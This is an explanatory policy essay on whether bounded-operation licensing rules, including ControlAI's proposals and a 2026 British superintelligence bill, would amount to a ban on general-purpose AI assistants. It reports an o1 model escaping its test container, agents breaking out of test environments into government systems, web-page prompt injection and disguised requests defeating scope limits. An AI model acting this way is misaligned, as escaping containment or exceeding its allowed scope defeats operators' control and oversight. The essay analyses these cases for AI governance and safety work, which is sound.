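# Whether Bounded-Operation Requirements Amount to a Ban on General-Purpose AI

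## What would a bounded-operation requirement ask of a developer?

A bounded-operation requirement requires the developer of an AI system to declare limits on the system's tasks, inputs and resources, and to show that the system stays within them. Campaigners and researchers who fear losing control of advanced AI have proposed licensing rules with some or all of these parts. Critics object that such a rule amounts to a ban on general assistants, because people use them for nearly anything and so no general assistant could comply. Some advocates accept this and say the purpose is to stop general-purpose AI, at least for now. Others disagree, arguing that developers can bound a general system or that a regulator can license bounded uses of one.

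General-purpose AI can perform a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't built for. ChatGPT, for example, drafts letters, corrects computer code and explains tax forms. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks, but it can still be powerful. AlphaFold, for example, is narrow, but it predicts the structures of proteins better than any person can.

Advocates also speak of Tool AI, which is not quite the same as narrow AI, though people often treat the terms as synonyms. *Keep The Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) uses the term for AI that stays under human control because it lacks at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high capability. A small language model counts because it is general but neither autonomous nor very capable. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, also counts because it is highly capable but narrow. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence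 (AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks), doesn't distinguish between "tool" and "narrow". Its submission to the White House, *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), contrasts both with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. A rule that allows every tool in Aguirre's sense would leave some general assistants on the market, whereas a rule that allows only narrow systems would leave none.

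### The three bounds of a chess program

The developer of a chess program can state each of the three bounds in a line. The task is to return a legal move for a given position. The input is a position, which consists of at most 32 pieces on 64 squares, whose turn it is, and a few facts about castling and earlier moves. For resources, the developer might declare one processor, five minutes per move and no network connection.

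It is also easy to show that the program keeps to these limits. Simple code can reject any input that is not a position and any output that is not a legal move, and the operating system can stop the process after five minutes. No one has to understand how the program chooses its moves. The strongest chess engines beat every living grandmaster using neural networks whose reasoning people cannot read, yet a developer can be very confident that such an engine will not write an email. Regulators would also have little reason to care about it. *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023), a chart of risk classes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, puts an AI system that only plays chess in the lowest class, which has no requirements for training or deployment.

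The same exercise works poorly for a general assistant. An accurate task bound would read something like "respond usefully to requests", and an accurate input bound would be any text, image or file, so neither excludes much. Only the resource bound still sets a meaningful limit, because a developer can cap the computing power behind each answer, the money an assistant may spend and the accounts it may open.

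### What the rule lists, and where the limit sits

The difficulty of meeting a bounded-operation requirement depends heavily on whether it uses an allow-list or a deny-list. An allow-list permits only tasks or inputs named in advance, while a deny-list permits everything except named capabilities or actions.

Under an allow-list rule, the developer lists the permitted behaviours and must show that the system cannot do anything else. Under a deny-list rule, someone, usually the regulator, lists the forbidden behaviours, and the developer must show that the system cannot do any of them. The two are logically interchangeable, since a drafter can turn an allow-list into a deny-list by forbidding everything not on it. In practice they differ in how they treat behaviour that nobody foresaw, which an allow-list forbids by default and a deny-list permits. General-purpose AI is partly defined by its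 ability to do tasks nobody planned for, so an allow-list rule conflicts directly with that definition. A deny-list rule does not, but it still requires the developer to prove that the system cannot do anything forbidden, which can be very hard for a system that accepts any input.

The leading AI companies already use deny-lists of a sort in their voluntary safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by an organisation that tests AI models, found that each policy it studied names capability thresholds, such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating autonomously or automating AI research. When a model approaches a threshold, the company commits to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to add safeguards on its use. This is milder than a bounded-operation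 requirement, because the company promises to react to a dangerous capability but does not have to prove that the capability is missing before proceeding.

A model-level bound limits what the trained model itself can do. A deployment-level bound limits one product or use built on a model, and the product's permissions, filters and surroundings enforce it. For example, one company could train a network that outputs nothing but chess moves, and another could put a large language model inside a chess app with a filter that passes only legal moves. Players would notice no difference, but someone who stole the first company's network would have a chess engine, while someone who stole the second company's model would have a general assistant. A deployment-level bound is easy to add and leaves the model's generality intact, so it appeals to people who think regulators can license bounded uses of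 general systems, but it fails whenever someone gets around the filter.

### ControlAI's four conditions

The fullest attempt to write a requirement of this kind into policy is ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, a plan from October 2024 for keeping superintelligence from being built for at least 20 years. The plan rests on four safety conditions, which *Critique of The Narrow Path* (2024), a short blog note, sets out as follows:

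- no AIs improving AIs;
- no AIs capable of breaking out of their environment;
- no unbounded AIs;
- a limit on general intelligence, so that no AI system reaches a superhuman level at general tasks.

The ban on unbounded AIs is the bounded-operation requirement itself. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained how the other conditions support it in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast episode of 25 October 2024. If an AI can improve itself, or can leave the virtual or physical space its operators put it in, any limit they set no longer holds. Miotti compared this to a prisoner who can open the cell. He cited OpenAI's tests of its o1 model that September. The testers had given o1 a computer security puzzle that was broken, and the model gained control of the machine hosting the puzzle, started a new environment and solved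 it there. It escaped one layer of containment but not the whole server. Even so, the case shows how a deployment-level bound can fail when a capable system is only pursuing its assigned task.

The condition on AIs improving AIs bars "found systems" from playing a major part in developing others. ControlAI uses this term for systems, including large language models, that mathematical optimisation has produced and no human wrote line by line. For Miotti, it would clearly be a violation if GPT-4 helped considerably with developing GPT-5, while using AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development or to design chips would be fine. There is a wide grey area between these cases, and Miotti acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already speeding up their engineers with their own models. The blog note's author objects to this condition most, arguing that the line between major and minor help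 is so fuzzy that the rule would be either too strict to implement or too weak to be useful. The author calls the ban on unbounded AIs reasonable, which counts slightly against the view that this ban is the extreme part of the plan, though it is one reader's opinion and the author describes it as "semi-weakly held".

Miotti conceded in the Future of Life Institute interview that nobody has a way to measure intelligence. To enforce the cap on general intelligence, regulators would have to rely on the amount of computing power that goes into a model, which he called only a proxy, though the best one available.

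### What "unbounded" means

ControlAI's policy brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which turns the conditions into powers for a national regulator, defines unbounded AIs as those that lack a safety case. It describes safety cases as "robust arguments for why the AI won't use the capabilities of concern". Under the brief, developers may not develop or deploy a system without one. Because the definition depends on evidence, two systems could have identical abilities and only one count as unbounded, if its developer lacked a good argument and the other developer had one. Some safety researchers use the word in roughly its ordinary sense, for an AI with no limits on what it does. *Bounded AI might be viable*, for example, uses it for a system that optimises without limit and that people cannot interrupt.

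Safety cases come from older industries, beginning with British nuclear power in the 1960s. The World Economic Forum (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them for the most advanced models partly because the developer may choose whatever methods suit the system. ControlAI adapted the safety case by tying the argument to a list of dangerous capabilities instead of one application in one setting. Because ControlAI's version does not mention any application, the developer of a general assistant would have to make an argument that covers everything users might do with it.

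Miotti compares the requirement to civil engineering, where a builder calculates how much load a bridge will bear before anyone drives over it. He thinks the equivalent is easy for narrow AI. The developer of a cancer scanner can point out that it was trained only on medical images and has no means of running code, and so can be confident that it won't hack anything. Miotti says AlphaFold likewise works only with protein structures, "especially" if nobody connects it to other tools. Both arguments mix facts about the model, such as what it was trained on, with facts about its deployment, such as what tools it can access.

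Miotti would require the developer of a general system to show that it will not produce certain things, such as help with biological weapons or classified information about nuclear weapons. The developer would not have to list everything the system may do. He said the developer could show this either by reading the model's internal workings well enough to rule the output out, or by guaranteeing that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not worked the chemistry out from other material. He believes this is possible in principle but said nobody had yet done it.

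ControlAI's condition is a deny-list rule. It restricts general-purpose AI less than the word "bounded" suggests, since an assistant that provably could not help with weapons or hacking would be free to do anything else, subject to the other conditions. The phrase "won't use" also leaves room for a developer to argue that a model has a dangerous capability but that safeguards prevent its use, which would be a deployment-level argument.

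ControlAI is less consistent about when the proof must exist. Miotti spoke of knowing a system's limits before deployment. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI's campaign page, says companies must demonstrate, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. The regulator brief also covers development, which would put the deadline before training. This earliest deadline is by far the hardest to meet. In the same interview, Miotti said that developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do before they finish training it, and that they keep discovering new capabilities up to a year later. If he is right, nobody training a large general model could honestly write the safety case that a pre-training deadline requires, and the rule would stop such training until the science improved.

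### The three licences

ControlAI proposes three licences alongside the prohibitions. The licence thresholds are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

A developer needs a training licence to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Applicants must present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that turns out to be too dangerous. Data centres and cloud providers that operate above 10^17 FLOP per second need a compute licence, and must track their hardware and check who their customers are. A facility running continuously at 10^17 FLOP per second would take 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the compute licence would cover data centres much too small to train a model of that size on any normal schedule. Developers who build a product on a licensed model need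 an application licence, which is meant to identify modifications that make the model more capable. Approval is automatic if there is no significant upgrade.

ControlAI's versions of the brief for different countries differ on whether applicants must declare a model's purpose, a point that matters to the ban objection. The British version does not require applicants for an application licence to declare anything about purpose. The American version, like ControlAI's submission to the White House, requires them to declare "the purpose or purposes and sector or sectors" for which they will use the model. This is the closest ControlAI's scheme comes to a declared task bound, and it applies to the deployment. The text sets no maximum number of purposes and leaves unclear whether a company could write "general assistance" and name every sector of the economy. A footnote explains that a company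 might otherwise develop a dangerous general-purpose model and then seek approval for only one narrow use of it. That concern makes sense only if ControlAI expected some general-purpose models to exist and to come before the regulator.

The licences don't replace the prohibitions, so a developer with a training licence still needs a safety case. The prohibitions also apply below the thresholds, so on a literal reading even a spam filter would need a safety case, though a very short one. The regulator could revoke a developer's licences, delete its systems and pursue it through the criminal law. Much of the scheme's strictness is still undecided, because a new board would set the key thresholds and capabilities after the regulator was established. ControlAI has since drafted bills for Britain and the United States.

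### The operational design domain

Car makers and their regulators have longer experience with declaring limits. In automated driving, an operational design domain is a deployment-level allow-list that states the conditions, such as road types and weather, under which a system should work properly. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow, so the maker specifies which conditions its claim covers.

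Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed extending the idea to general multi-modal models, which handle several kinds of material, such as text and images. Her examples were GPT-3, Claude and Stable Diffusion. She argues that, without a declared domain, assessing the safety of such models is intractable, because they have too many applications, each with its own risks. She compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. In her view, assessors should carry out a separate risk assessment for each intended use and need not first evaluate a general model for every conceivable task.

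Khlaaf's domain has five headings: the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm can enter or spread (such as training data, input data and interfaces), the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. For a given application, the assessor goes through every heading and lists the hazards that could arise from their combination. Each hazard gets a score that combines its severity, from 1 for catastrophic to 4 for minor, with its likelihood, from A for frequent to E for improbable. In one example, a skin cancer classifier misses cancers in patients with darker skin because developers trained it on too few images of darker skin. Khlaaf scores this 2B, critical and probable. The developer then makes changes to reduce the risk, the assessor scores it again, and they repeat this until no unacceptable risk remains.

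This meets the requirement to declare a domain much better than the requirement to show that the model stays inside it. Khlaaf acknowledges that engineers cannot quantify the failure rates of these models as they can for conventional control systems, and that many of the methods that build confidence in ordinary software do not carry over. The designer of a machine-learning model decides how it learns but not what it learns. An assessor can use a declared domain to decide where to look for problems, but the declaration does not establish that a general model will stay inside the domain once people start using it.

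### How many of the bounds the proposals contain

Few proposals include all three bounds, and some mainly limit resources. *Taking control* (2023) called for a worldwide prohibition on developing AI with more than 10^24 FLOP, which it put at around the size of ChatGPT. Under the regime in *The Closing Window* (2026), states would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power and gather the larger clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also restrict research that could undermine the cap, including research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, but people could keep using existing AI systems. Such a rule would halt the growth of general-purpose AI without making today's assistants any less general.

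A restriction on research is closer to a task bound, though it limits what researchers may work on rather than what products may do. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) limits computing power and also restricts research that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose systems towards superintelligence, but it encourages work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. The Future of Life Institute has instead proposed risk tiers based on a system's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. The tier determines how much the developer must supply, from registration up to a safety case, so generality makes approval more demanding without ruling it out.

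ControlAI's American text comes closer to the full set than these do. It includes declared purposes, forbidden capabilities and a limit on access to outside systems, which the regulator can impose even where the operator has authorised the access, but it has no input bound. Khlaaf's scheme requires an assessor to examine input data and interfaces, among other things, but sets no ceiling on computing power. Input bounds are the rarest of the three, but they were important in the chess program, where a developer could be sure about the outputs partly because the program accepted only chess positions.

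## Could a general assistant pass?

Suppose a company applies for a licence for a chat assistant that answers questions on any subject, searches the web, and writes and runs short programs. The company must specify the assistant's tasks, inputs and resources, and provide evidence that it stays within all three. Critics of bounded-operation requirements argue that the company could not meet these conditions. They say a task description broad enough to cover what customers do with the assistant would exclude nothing, while a narrower one would not describe the product the company wants to sell. Even with a sensible description, they argue, the company could not prove that the assistant will keep to it, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody can tell from the weights what it will do with the next request.

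Declaring limits and proving them are separate difficulties, so it helps to fill in the form before turning to the evidence.

### Filling in the form

Limits on resources are easy to set and enforce. The company might declare two minutes of processor time per reply, fifty web pages per conversation, no purchases, and an isolated virtual machine for running code, which it wipes after every conversation. Its servers can track all of this and cut the assistant off without anyone needing to know what the model is doing, and an inspector can check the meters. But isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's o1 took over the machine hosting its puzzle, and web access lets the assistant reach computers that the company does not meter. ControlAI's regulator brief would let the regulator refuse web access altogether if it judged the scope unsafe. Resource limits also do little to control the content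 of answers, since a dangerous answer may take no more computing than a harmless one.

Inputs are harder to bound. The company can restrict their form, for example to text of up to 50,000 words and images below a certain size, and simple code can check this before anything reaches the model. Restricting their meaning is difficult because no program can reliably decide whether a paragraph is a harmless request. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about the same lethal dose in the same words. This difficulty doesn't come from the number of possible messages. There are also more chess positions than anyone could list, but a short program can check whether an arrangement of pieces is a chess position. With web access, the assistant also reads pages that strangers wrote, some of which may contain instructions aimed at it. The company could allow only a list of approved sites, which would be a real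 input bound, but customers would lose most of what they use web search for.

A company would struggle to fill in the form's task box for a general assistant. A broad entry such as "write letters" covers threats as well as thank-you notes. A precise entry such as "write a cover letter from a CV" is much easier to check, but the company would need thousands like it, and the product would still have to refuse any request that nobody foresaw. A product with thousands of precise entries might be very useful and sell well, but it would still be a bundle of narrow products.

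Researchers who write safety tests for AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) have run into the same problem. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 sets of these tests for rules precise enough to check an agent's actions against. Of the 25 sets for agents that work in a single domain, five had such rules for the agent as a whole. One rule barred an airline agent from helping with a booking once any part of the flight had been flown. None of the 55 sets for general-purpose agents had such rules. Thirty-eight gave the agent no safety policy, and 14 gave only general goals. This suggests that such rules may be impossible to write for general-purpose agents, but it doesn't prove it, since 20 of the 25 single-domain sets lacked them too.

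European legislators faced a similar difficulty. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the Act at first covered only AI systems with a specific intended purpose, and legislators added a section on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The Act now treats a model as one component of a system and gives model providers and system providers very different duties.

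### The same application under four rules

A general assistant could pass or fail, depending on whether the rule uses an allow-list or a deny-list and whether it applies to the trained model or to the product.

| Rule | What the company must show | Result for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-list, model level | The model can do nothing outside the listed tasks | Fails, whatever the standard of proof |
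| Allow-list, deployment level | The product carries out only the listed tasks | Can pass, but only as a narrower product |
| Deny-list, model level | The model is unable to do anything on the forbidden list | Could stay general, but needs proof that an ability is absent |
| Deny-list, deployment level | The product's safeguards stop forbidden outputs | Can pass and stay general, if the regulator accepts some failure rate |

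The objection is right almost by definition only for the model-level allow-list. A model trained on text about everything will have abilities that no list includes, and without such abilities it would not be a general model.

Under a deployment-level allow-list, the company could relaunch its assistant as a tool for scheduling medical appointments, but it would have to show that the tool sticks to scheduling. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models stay within such limits. It used written instructions to set up each of 20 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) as 21 different single-purpose assistants, then put 3,351 unrelated exam questions to them. On average, the models failed to turn away 12% of the questions. When another model had reworded the same questions to look relevant to the assistant's job, the figure rose to 71%. One of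 the best performers, a Mistral model, turned away 76% of the disguised questions in English, but it accepted only 73% of the legitimate ones.

These were 2025 models constrained only by instructions, and better prompts raised some of the scores considerably. The off-topic answers were harmless in themselves, but an allow-list rule would still count them as breaches. Breaches can also happen when the user isn't trying to cause one. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a goal outside their stated limits, and the eight models tested kept to the limits in between 34% and 87% of runs.

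Ordinary code outside the model can enforce some limits much more firmly. Hong and colleagues reviewed the rules for three single-domain agents and judged that code could enforce 74% of them, mostly with simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. This check works because cancelling a ticket is a distinct action with a few fields to check. A chat assistant's output is mostly text, though, and the rules they judged code could not enforce included ones about tone, made-up information and common-sense judgement.

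The web tool is a problem for the model-level deny-list. Suppose the company removes all chemistry from the training data, one of the routes Andrea Miotti of ControlAI described. Even if it could prove that the model contains no chemistry knowledge, the assistant could look the chemistry up. The company would have to show that the model could not use what it found, which is a much stronger claim about a system sold for its ability to read and work with unfamiliar material.

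So the company has a realistic chance of licensing the product it sells only under the deployment-level deny-list. Whether it succeeds depends on how much proof the regulator requires.

### How many clean tests would be enough

Suppose the company draws n requests at random from those the assistant will face in use, runs them all and finds no breach. If the true breach rate is p, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which that chance is 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the company finds one breach, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

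A hypothetical assistant that handles a billion requests a day receives 365 billion a year. If the regulator tolerates an average of one breach a year, the company must show that the rate is below one in 365 billion, which takes about 1.1 trillion tests without a breach. At a billion tests a day, this would take three years. Whatever its traffic, a company that wants to show that breaches average no more than one in a given period must test three times as many requests as it receives in that period. The result would apply only to the version tested, so a company that updates its model every few months would never finish a three-year test. The answers would also need grading, and an automatic grader that raised one false alarm per million answers would leave about 1.1 million for people to check.

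If the regulator instead tolerates one breach in 10,000 requests, 30,000 clean tests are enough, which a large company could easily run. But at a billion requests a day, that standard allows 100,000 breaches a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that expected failures equal the failure rate times the number of requests, so models with similar benchmark scores can differ roughly tenfold in the number of failures they would cause in use.

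Existing public tests are far too small to verify even the easier standard. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviewed eight sets of test prompts, the largest of which had 2,100. If a model produces no harmful outputs on that set, the result supports a limit of only about one harmful output in 700 prompts. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, a model that produces something harmful once in every thousand prompts would still pass without a harmful output 73% of the time. According to the paper, reducing the chance of such a false pass below 5% would take about 3,000 prompts.

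So the same assistant, with the same safeguards and test results, could get a licence under one standard and have no chance under the other. ControlAI's definition of a safety case as "robust arguments" includes no acceptable rate of bad answers. A regulator would presumably set different rates for different harms, since one bad answer in 10,000 may be acceptable for tax advice but is clearly unacceptable for help with biological weapons. For the worst harms, testing alone will not get the company a licence. It would also need an argument based on how the system is built, like the chess developer's argument that the code rejects anything that is not a move.

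### Why hostile users spoil the calculation

The rule of three assumes that each test is independent of the others and that the tests resemble real use. Neither assumption holds for hostile users. An ordinary customer may find a weakness by chance, but an attacker looks for one, learns from each refusal, and reuses and shares any wording that works.

Suppose one ordinary request in a billion gets past the safeguards. With a billion requests a day, the company would expect about one breach a day. If someone then posts the successful wording online and 10,000 people copy it, the company could have 10,000 breaches the next day, from the same model with the same safeguards. The company's tests accurately measured the breach rate for randomly drawn requests, but that rate doesn't apply when people deliberately reuse wording that works.

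Khlaaf draws a related distinction between hardware and software. Hardware parts fail at random, from radiation for instance, so engineers can measure how often they fail. Software fails because of something in its design, and the failure persists until someone changes that design. She considers it infeasible to measure software safety as though failures were random. The results from Lei and colleagues fit this view. The failure rate rose from 12% to 71% while the models and the underlying questions stayed the same, so there was no single breach rate for a regulator to write into a licence.

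The company can hire its own attackers, and a sensible regulator would require it to. If they found no failures, the result would show that the assistant withstood those attackers in the time they had. That would be useful, but no formula can convert it into an upper limit on what others will find later.

### Describing the conditions of use

Even without attackers, a test result means little unless the tests match the conditions of use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a program that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. If the pictures matched the proportions of cats and dogs in Germany, the figure would be 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, but they had no agreed description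 of where the program would be used.

Engineers who certify automated vehicles give such a description in the operational design domain, and recent work has made these domains more exact. Wiesbrock, using automatic train operation as an example, lists what a train may meet, such as track layouts, signals and weather, and assigns each a probability. Testers can then draw cases in realistic proportions and calculate in advance how much testing is enough. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from records of actual operation, because experts struggle to specify beforehand how all the conditions affect one another. They represent each recorded condition as a point in a space of measurable quantities, such as speed and altitude. Their method scores a new condition by how close it is to the recorded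 points and counts it as inside the domain if the score is high enough. They tested the method on artificial data and on a real case from aviation.

The chat company probably could not do the same, because requests have no natural equivalent of altitude. Software can turn messages into numbers and measure the distances between them. But when Lei and colleagues plotted their questions for a medical scheduling assistant in roughly this way, the disguised questions had moved closer to the genuine ones. A test based on closeness would therefore tend to let in the requests it was most important to catch. The company would also need records of use before it was allowed to deploy the assistant, although data from a limited trial might help.

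*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models. The domain is a certified set of situations that takes into account what the agent is permitted to do as well as what it is physically able to do. A robot may be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, for example, but hospital policy may forbid it at certain hours. All the guarantees that depend on the domain lapse once the agent leaves it, so the scheme relies on a monitor that estimates whether the agent is still inside. For a robot, cameras and a clock provide much of the information the monitor needs. But whether a chat assistant is inside its domain depends largely on what the user intends to do with the answer, which the company has no sensor to detect.

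### Howard's comparison with computers

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that no amount of evidence could settle the matter, because general models are general-purpose computing devices. He was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developing the most advanced models. Nobody can make a computer that its owner could never use to email a blackmail threat, and the law does not require manufacturers of computers or pens to try. By the same reasoning, the only way to guarantee that people will not misuse a model is to keep them from using it directly and offer them a restricted service instead.

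Howard thinks this would be dangerous in its own right. People inside the companies would still have the unrestricted model, and anyone else who wanted to compete would have a strong motive to train or steal one. He wants governments to regulate high-risk uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and leave model development alone.

This argument against model-level guarantees is hard to answer. A thief who has the weights of a general model can run it without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The argument is weaker against licences for products. Howard's own example of a restricted service is ChatGPT, which he describes as "a tightly controlled narrow service interface", and the company in the worked example wants to license something very similar. The argument also assumes that a guarantee must rule out misuse completely.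 If a regulator accepts a stated failure rate, the company does not have to meet that standard.

One of Howard's premises was that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models cause no harm until someone uses them. This is harder to defend now than it was in 2023, when most models only produced text, because agents can act on other machines while their developers are still testing them.

### The dispute over "found systems"

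Another objection is that ControlAI's rules would catch almost everything, whatever a developer managed to prove. *Critique of The Narrow Path* raises this objection to the condition against AIs improving AIs, and its author repeated it when ControlAI presented its plan on an online forum in October 2024. ControlAI answered that it had introduced the term "found systems" to limit the burden. The rule would apply only to those systems, "a very small subset of all AI activities", and would not affect most harmless software. The critic replied that this definition seemed to cover nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, because their weights come from optimisation, so the rule was still fairly onerous.

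Both sides have a point. Found systems are a small part of the world's software, most of which programmers wrote by hand, but they include practically every product that people now call AI. The definition therefore does little to exempt general assistants. But the exchange was about which systems may help to develop others, so it does not show that the ban on unbounded AIs would take ChatGPT off the market. An assistant could comply with the rule on AIs improving AIs by playing no major part in building another AI.

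That would be a real burden for the company in the worked example, because its assistant writes code. Some customers will want help training their own models, and the code for that looks much like code for other statistical work. The ban is also broader in ControlAI's regulator brief than in its forum answer. The brief bars any AI system from improving or building another, and mentions systems that no human wrote directly only as a particular concern. The company would have to add AI development to its list of forbidden tasks and then show that its safeguards could recognise it.

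## What would the bills of 2026 prohibit?

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Both bills make a developer's legal position depend on limits to what its models can do, and both cover the abilities of the trained model as well as those of the finished product. They come closest to a model-level deny-list, under which a general assistant can stay general if it lacks certain forbidden abilities. Neither is a pure bounded-operation requirement, because neither makes developers declare the tasks and inputs of every AI system and prove that the system keeps to them.

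An applicant for a licence must prove that its system lacks a forbidden ability, which the maker of a general assistant can rarely do, whereas under a criminal ban the prosecutor normally has to prove that the system has the ability. Each bill shifts some of this burden back to the developer, the British one through a presumption and the American one through a system of approvals.

### Superintelligence in the British bill

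Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to Parliament on 8 September. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The clause numbers below come from the May 2026 draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. ControlAI may have revised some details before September, but the central definition hardly changed. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a news report by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the introduced bill's definition, which has "capability" instead of the draft's "capabilities", and describes the same kinds of offences.

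Clause 3 defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition includes no test of intelligence or generality. It might cover a narrow program that could disable every police radio in the country, but it would not cover a system that could diagnose illnesses, write novels and pass every university exam if that system had no way to defeat the authorities.

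An assistant on sale in late 2026 would probably not meet this definition. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AI agents had broken out of test environments and accessed government systems. A prosecutor could argue that such an agent had circumvented the authorities, but would also have to show that the agent could seriously damage national security.

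### Four skills that developers may not improve

The bill would affect ordinary AI companies mainly through what it calls precursor skills, abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four of them in regulations, and could add others with Parliament's approval:

- breaking into computer systems and networks;
- persuading or deceiving people into actions that would foreseeably cause serious harm;
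- obtaining or controlling enough money, credit or business income to acquire services, staff or other resources;
- designing, making or procuring dangerous technology, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and harmful robots.

A skill counts only if the system can exercise it independently. People may give the system resources or instructions, but if they meaningfully direct the important steps, the system is not acting independently. A hacking tool that a security consultant directs at each step would not have the first skill.

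The offences concern improving these skills, and no clause makes it an offence merely to have one. Clause 7 prohibits activities designed to produce a "material improvement" in a precursor skill. Good intentions, a voluntary safety code and a wider research purpose are not defences. Developers who did not aim for an improvement can still commit the offence by being reckless. Under clause 8, recklessness requires that the work carried a substantial risk of helping to develop superintelligence, and that the developer failed to consider that risk properly, or went ahead anyway, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. The court presumes there was such a risk if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill.

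Suppose the company with the chat assistant trains its next version in Manchester. The old version could break into 20 of 100 test networks without help, and the new one can break into 35, although nobody trained it to hack. Clause 13 counts an improvement as material if an expert would see it as a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, and an expert probably would here. The court would then presume that the company had run a substantial risk, so the prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that better hacking brings superintelligence closer, which is perhaps the most disputed point in the case. The presumption wouldn't be enough to convict the company, and the main question at trial would be whether the company had behaved reasonably.

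The draft does not specify the baseline for measuring an improvement. If it is the previous version, a company could release a new model that was no better at the four skills. But a start-up that trains its first model from scratch has no previous version. Its model would improve from no hacking ability to some, and an expert might call that meaningful even if every rival product were better at hacking. A court could avoid this result by comparing the model with those already on sale, though the draft does not require this. The definition of "material" also applies only "for the purposes of" clause 13, so the word is undefined in clauses 7 and 8.

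The list also covers some narrow AI. An automated trading system may control financial assets without human direction, and its owner wants it to get better at making money. Read literally, clause 7 could make improving the system in this way a serious crime. A defence lawyer would reply that clause 5 limits precursor skills to those in which greater proficiency reasonably indicates that a system is close to superintelligence, and that skill at trading shares does not indicate this. This is a sensible reading, but clause 5 also requires the Home Secretary to list financial resource acquisition as a precursor skill, so the defence might fail.

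### Precautions and automated research

Clause 13 requires the Home Secretary to prescribe precautions that developers must take to avoid material improvements in the four skills. Developers would have to screen their training data for content that contributes to the skills, and make sure training does not reward the system for using them. They would also have to identify and manage other abilities that carry over into the four skills.

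The duty to manage such abilities is the hardest to reconcile with a general assistant. A model that gets better at finding mistakes in its user's code also gets better at finding mistakes to exploit in someone else's, and one that becomes a more tactful negotiator may become a better manipulator. Clause 13 lets the government decide which precautions to require. These could be mild, such as extra testing and some filtered data, or they could force a company to hold back its model's programming ability.

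The bill also restrains the government. Before making the regulations, the Home Secretary must give Parliament an assessment that sets out the threats, explains how each precaution reduces them, and gives evidence that the precautions restrict no more than the threats require. The government must review this assessment at least every six months. The burden on each developer must be proportionate to the risk that its work will materially improve a precursor skill, so the maker of a spam filter should have little to do. This proportionality duty applies only to the regulations, not to the offence of deliberately improving a skill or the presumption in clause 8, which are in the bill itself.

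Clause 14 bans automated AI research. It covers work towards letting AI systems carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". A system has material autonomy if it influences the aims, designs or methods and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. Because this test is based on human approval, it avoids some of the vagueness in ControlAI's earlier distinction between major and minor help. The clause is stricter about chips than ControlAI was in 2024, when Andrea Miotti of ControlAI said that using AI to design them would be fine. The 2026 draft covers the design of specialised AI hardware if the system does it with material autonomy.

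This clause would affect how the leading companies work. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A company doing this in Britain would have to get human approval for the designs and methods before each important stage, but it could still sell the resulting assistant to the public.

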